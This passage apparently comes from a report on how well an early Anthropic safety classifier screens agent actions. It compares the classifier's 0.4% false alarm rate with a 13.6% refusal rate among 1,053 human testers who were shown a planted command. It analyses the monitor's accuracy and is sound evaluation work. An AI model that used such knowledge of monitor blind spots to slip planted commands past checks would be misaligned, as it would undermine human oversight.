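Anthropic also measured the early classifier's false alarm rate. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, or about two in a day of 500 actions. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the 1,053 testers. Some of the 143 who refused the planted command may have refused many other commands too, in which case even the 13.6% refusal rate would overstate how well the testers detected it.
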